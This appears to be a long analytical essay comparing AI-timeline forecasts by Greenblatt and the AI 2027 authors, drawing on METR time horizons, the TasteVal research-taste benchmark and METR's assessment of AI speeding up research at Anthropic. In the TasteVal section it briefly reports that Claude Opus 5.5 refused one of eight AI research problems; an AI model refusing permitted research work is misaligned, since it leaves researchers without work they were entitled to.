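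The 27 hours are not directly comparable with GPT-5's score, because METR has changed its tasks. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89. The human times behind the scores are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to account for this uncertainty. Errors as large as the differences between individual testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the 1.8-fold difference between 15 hours and 27. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but ErnestScribbler could not test what would happen if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

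The doubling time is therefore the better guide, and Greenblatt's 170 days was too slow. But 110 days is still longer than 85, and there is little sign that the doublings are getting shorter. In April Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, almost the same as METR's figure in November 2026. Progress on METR's tasks has been a fast exponential, so Greenblatt has been right so far to doubt that it would turn superexponential this early.

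Others' forecasts were too high. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in March 2026 that AI would have a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year. She also doubted that her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure it, so the 27-hour figure does not quite refute her guess.

### From benchmark tasks to an engineer's job

The second disagreement depends partly on the first. Lifland had set the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of work on METR's scale because he also thought that benchmark tasks were easier than real ones. Going from one month to ten years takes about seven doublings, or about two and a half years if each takes 4.5 months. On the AI 2027 forecast's central superexponential curve, each doubling takes less than two months by then, and all seven take about nine months. Someone can therefore agree with Greenblatt that the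 gap is large and still expect AI to cross it quickly.

Help from AI could shorten it further. In a forum discussion, one forecaster who expected AI research to be automated by the end of 2028 conceded that even a one-year horizon would very likely not be enough to automate it. The forecaster was relying on AI to speed up the research along the way, and on the chance of another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, which may have cut the doubling time from seven months to four.

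Greenblatt's own experiments in 2026 pointed to a large gap. Alongside the software projects, he gave the AIs the hard AI research problem of improving something that people had already optimised well. The results were also easy to check, but the AIs made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a bit over a week. They were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

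He had also been trying to automate AI safety research. The AIs could do relatively straightforward pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they made poor choices and overrated poor results. Greenblatt called poor taste and judgement the biggest obstacle in these projects. He partly made up for it by having the AIs work much more thoroughly than a person would, which included a lot of low-value work. Taste was also often the main bottleneck in his software tasks with looser instructions, so it affects engineering as well as the choice of research.

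Most AI research differs from the software projects because a typical experiment at an AI company either uses a lot of computing power or takes judgement to design and interpret. Some of the work is easy to check, including many internal tools and efficient versions of experiments written from precise specifications. But to replace people in the rest, AI would have to learn as much from each expensive experiment as the best human experts do. In a piece published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that this was at least several years away if AIs' taste kept improving at the same rate. He added that AIs might speed up research a lot before then, since very fast engineers with mediocre taste would already be a great help.

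### AI that chooses its own experiments

Six months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something very close to the skill that Greenblatt thought was years away. Its eight AI research problems cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, the model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100, a widely used AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

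Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same chip, time limits and coding assistant, and the best attempt at each became the baseline. The score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a result, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2.

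Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changes its score. The best models' score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

This is the strongest evidence against Greenblatt on the second point. In April he expected AI to take years to match top experts at getting results from limited computing power, but by October a model was ahead of them overall on the seven problems it attempted. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 forecast, using the settings Kokotajlo had chosen in August 2026. This moved the median date for artificial superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call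 this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the trend continues, carries over to research at AI companies, and holds for the parts of research taste they did not measure.

A good reason to discount the result is that the problems have quick, reliable scores, like the work at which Greenblatt had already found AI to be strong. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, so 0.54 may understate how well the model compares with them.

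The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Models are also improving slowly at predicting how an experiment will turn out. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction in October 2030. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model from Anthropic, rarely checked whether an improvement could be due to chance.

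### New ideas and the choice of problem

The models did well, but an AI reviewer compared 540 of their final submissions with the published literature and found no new components. About 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts contained none either. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case TasteVal can't be used to tell whether people are better at it than models.

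Models do worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then built 92 pairs from the ratings given with strong confidence. Human researchers agreed with the preferences in these pairs about 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computer science later wrote. The AIs were reasonably good at finding the directions that researchers pursued but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

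METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the proposed tests useful. All these results favour Greenblatt, but less strongly than they appear to. In the first two comparisons, an AI scores well by agreeing with human researchers, so one with good but unusual ideas would score badly.

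### The gap inside companies

Performance on a company's own work is the most direct test of the second disagreement, because Greenblatt meant his two years to cover the gap between benchmarks and such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

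Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap from data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons he estimated for METR's method were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In April, Greenblatt had put the difference between METR's tasks and typical tasks at AI companies at a factor of 2 or 3, and did not think it was growing quickly. Naam's factors are much less certain than direct measurements would be, because he inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index.

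If 33 is about right, AI needs five more doublings to do as well on OpenAI's internal tasks as it now does on METR's. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a year and a half. This is close to Greenblatt's two years, and a long time for anyone who expected benchmark success to lead quickly to automated engineering. It could take longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. However, four months is a short period, and staff may have been giving the AIs harder work as the models improved.

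## How far AI already speeds up AI research, and how both forecasts moved

Greenblatt and AI 2027 also had to assume how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. If partial automation doubles the pace of progress, work that used to take two years takes one. This assumption lies behind both the longest delay in AI 2027's forecast, in December 2025, and the forecast's return to 2027 in November 2026.

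### Faster workers and faster progress

In August 2026, the AI 2027 team cited a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI made AI research staff 1.7 times as productive. In November, they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The second claim is much stronger, because progress also depends on computing power.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained how to convert one number into the other. More productive researchers speed up only algorithmic progress, and they still need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the workers' uplift. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in 2025, the formula is:

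speed-up of overall progress = (1 + √uplift) / 2

| Workers' uplift | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |

Greenblatt's estimate therefore corresponds to progress about 15% faster, while speeding up progress 1.7-fold would require workers to be almost six times as productive. Even that may not be enough, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that doubling Anthropic's pace of progress now takes a tenfold uplift, with each researcher doing ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would speed up progress less than that uplift would.

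The amount of code engineers write is an even poorer guide to progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies a researcher uplift of more than two if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. By the formula above, an uplift of two speeds up progress by only about 20%.

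### The AI 2027 authors revise their dates

The AI Futures Model replaced the original AI 2027 forecast in December 2025. It simulates how automation feeds back into the pace of research. Its dates for fully automated coding were three to five years later than before, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

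By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The change came mostly from METR's time horizons, where new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

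The authors were uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more methods and gave the most weight to one based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they take the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

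time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The inputs are very uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Correcting for one unusually strong model gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move Kokotajlo's date to November 2027. But in an earlier study, METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the uplift starts at 1.2 instead of 2 and the doubling time is 5 months, Kokotajlo's date becomes May 2029.

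The other new method extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because he chose each method's inputs by judgement, and the authors acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views.

They also graded the scenario's predictions and found that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but China had not brought its AI companies together in a national project, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. AI's help with research also lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in 2025.

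After this, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland had added time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. They also clarified that their forecasts now assumed companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

### Greenblatt's April forecast

In April 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%. He gave AI R&D parity about a 30% chance by the same date, with a median of early 2031. One reason for the increase was that AIs had completed large software projects for him.

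In comments on the AI 2027 authors' April update, Greenblatt first gave early 2031 as his median for full automation and placed his forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he moved to slightly later dates and decided that his forecast was close to Lifland's, except that he expected the Automated Coder somewhat sooner and TED-AI somewhat later.

A reader pointed out that benchmark trends could not explain how much Greenblatt's forecast had changed. At the latest rate, AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in February 2029, only six months earlier than Greenblatt had calculated after GPT-5, but the median he first gave in the comments was about two years earlier than his previous one. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, an earlier start to superexponential growth and more acceleration from AI itself.

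Greenblatt was sceptical of the biggest claims about that acceleration. In the April survey, after Anthropic had built its Mythos Preview model, its staff reported an average productivity uplift of 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if this were true. But he wanted to know what Anthropic had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering.

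### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October that year, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR did not have access to everything in Anthropic's internal systems or unrestricted use of unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

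METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

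METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, although other factors had probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

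Anthropic also had money at stake, since it was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). But its public estimate had been more cautious than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

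### From METR's estimate to a forecast of 2027

Five days after METR published, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

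They put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, matching it to April 2027 in the story, just after the superhuman coder arrives. That lead depends on how one makes the comparison, because the scenario gives its speed-ups for algorithmic progress alone. By the formula above, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast. The scenario passes that level before January 2027, when algorithmic progress is already three times as fast, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule. The lead is larger if new ideas have become harder to find, because people working without AI would then be slower than they used to be, and AI would be contributing more than a comparison with past progress suggests.

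All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They reached dates for it in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
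| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least trust. It comes from simulations the authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier, and a surprise that large may mean the model itself is wrong. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The taste, automation and self-reported uplift trends don't include further speed-up from automation, and most of them still reach 2027. However, they rely on a short period of fast progress, reports from Anthropic's staff, or both.

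The table below lists the forecasts from Greenblatt and the AI 2027 authors since December 2025. Before August 2026, the AI 2027 authors had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median early 2032 | Unclear |
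| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | About 26% by the end of 2028 | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | AI R&D parity | About 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median November 2027; 80% interval January 2027 to April 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |
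| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median January 2030; 80% interval June 2027 to October 2070 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Median January 2029; 80% interval January 2027 to January 2050 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | All the AI 2027 update's authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
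| November 2026 | All the AI 2027 update's authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI still causes 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

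Anthropic's acceleration could also have happened without help from AI. nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, and neither company has sped up twice, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the public scores well, but METR based its judgement about the cause mostly on non-public evidence.

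The new scores might also reflect a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also pointed out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not an increase in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of that computing power when they become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling it relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast. This is a serious gap in the public case, but such a doubling would not explain the whole speed-up, since dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for AI and other causes.

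Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, which reached 12 in informal polls in October. Even an uplift of 7 would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 and makes progress only 10% to 12% faster. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it suggests a far smaller effect than the one METR inferred at Anthropic.

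Other data from OpenAI show a similar pattern. Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Researchers may be running better or larger experiments, which a simple count would miss. But if experiments are the bottleneck, writing code faster will not speed up research much.

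METR later found that OpenAI's pretraining had also begun to improve faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. A backlog can produce such a burst of progress only once, so extrapolating from the burst would give dates that are too early.

Even if AI is already speeding up its own development, full automation may not lead quickly to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Doubling the pace of progress without running short of computing power for experiments is evidence against the most pessimistic economic models, but a shortage could still appear later. Tadepalli adds that METR's assessment is not evidence about whether an AI that excels at AI research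 will soon match experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. The 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI before 2028 also depends on AI matching experts in those fields.

### Where Greenblatt stands

METR's estimate is also well above what Greenblatt had expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A speed-up of 1.7 would also require an uplift above 4, the level he said would radically shorten his timelines.

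Greenblatt moved to METR in autumn 2026, and Cotra credits him with helping on the modelling in her article about the Anthropic assessment. He has not published a new set of probabilities since his last full forecast in April. If he accepts METR's figures, his current dates are probably earlier than the ones he gave then. How much earlier depends on how much of the acceleration he attributes to AI, and on whether he still expects poor research taste to hold AI back.
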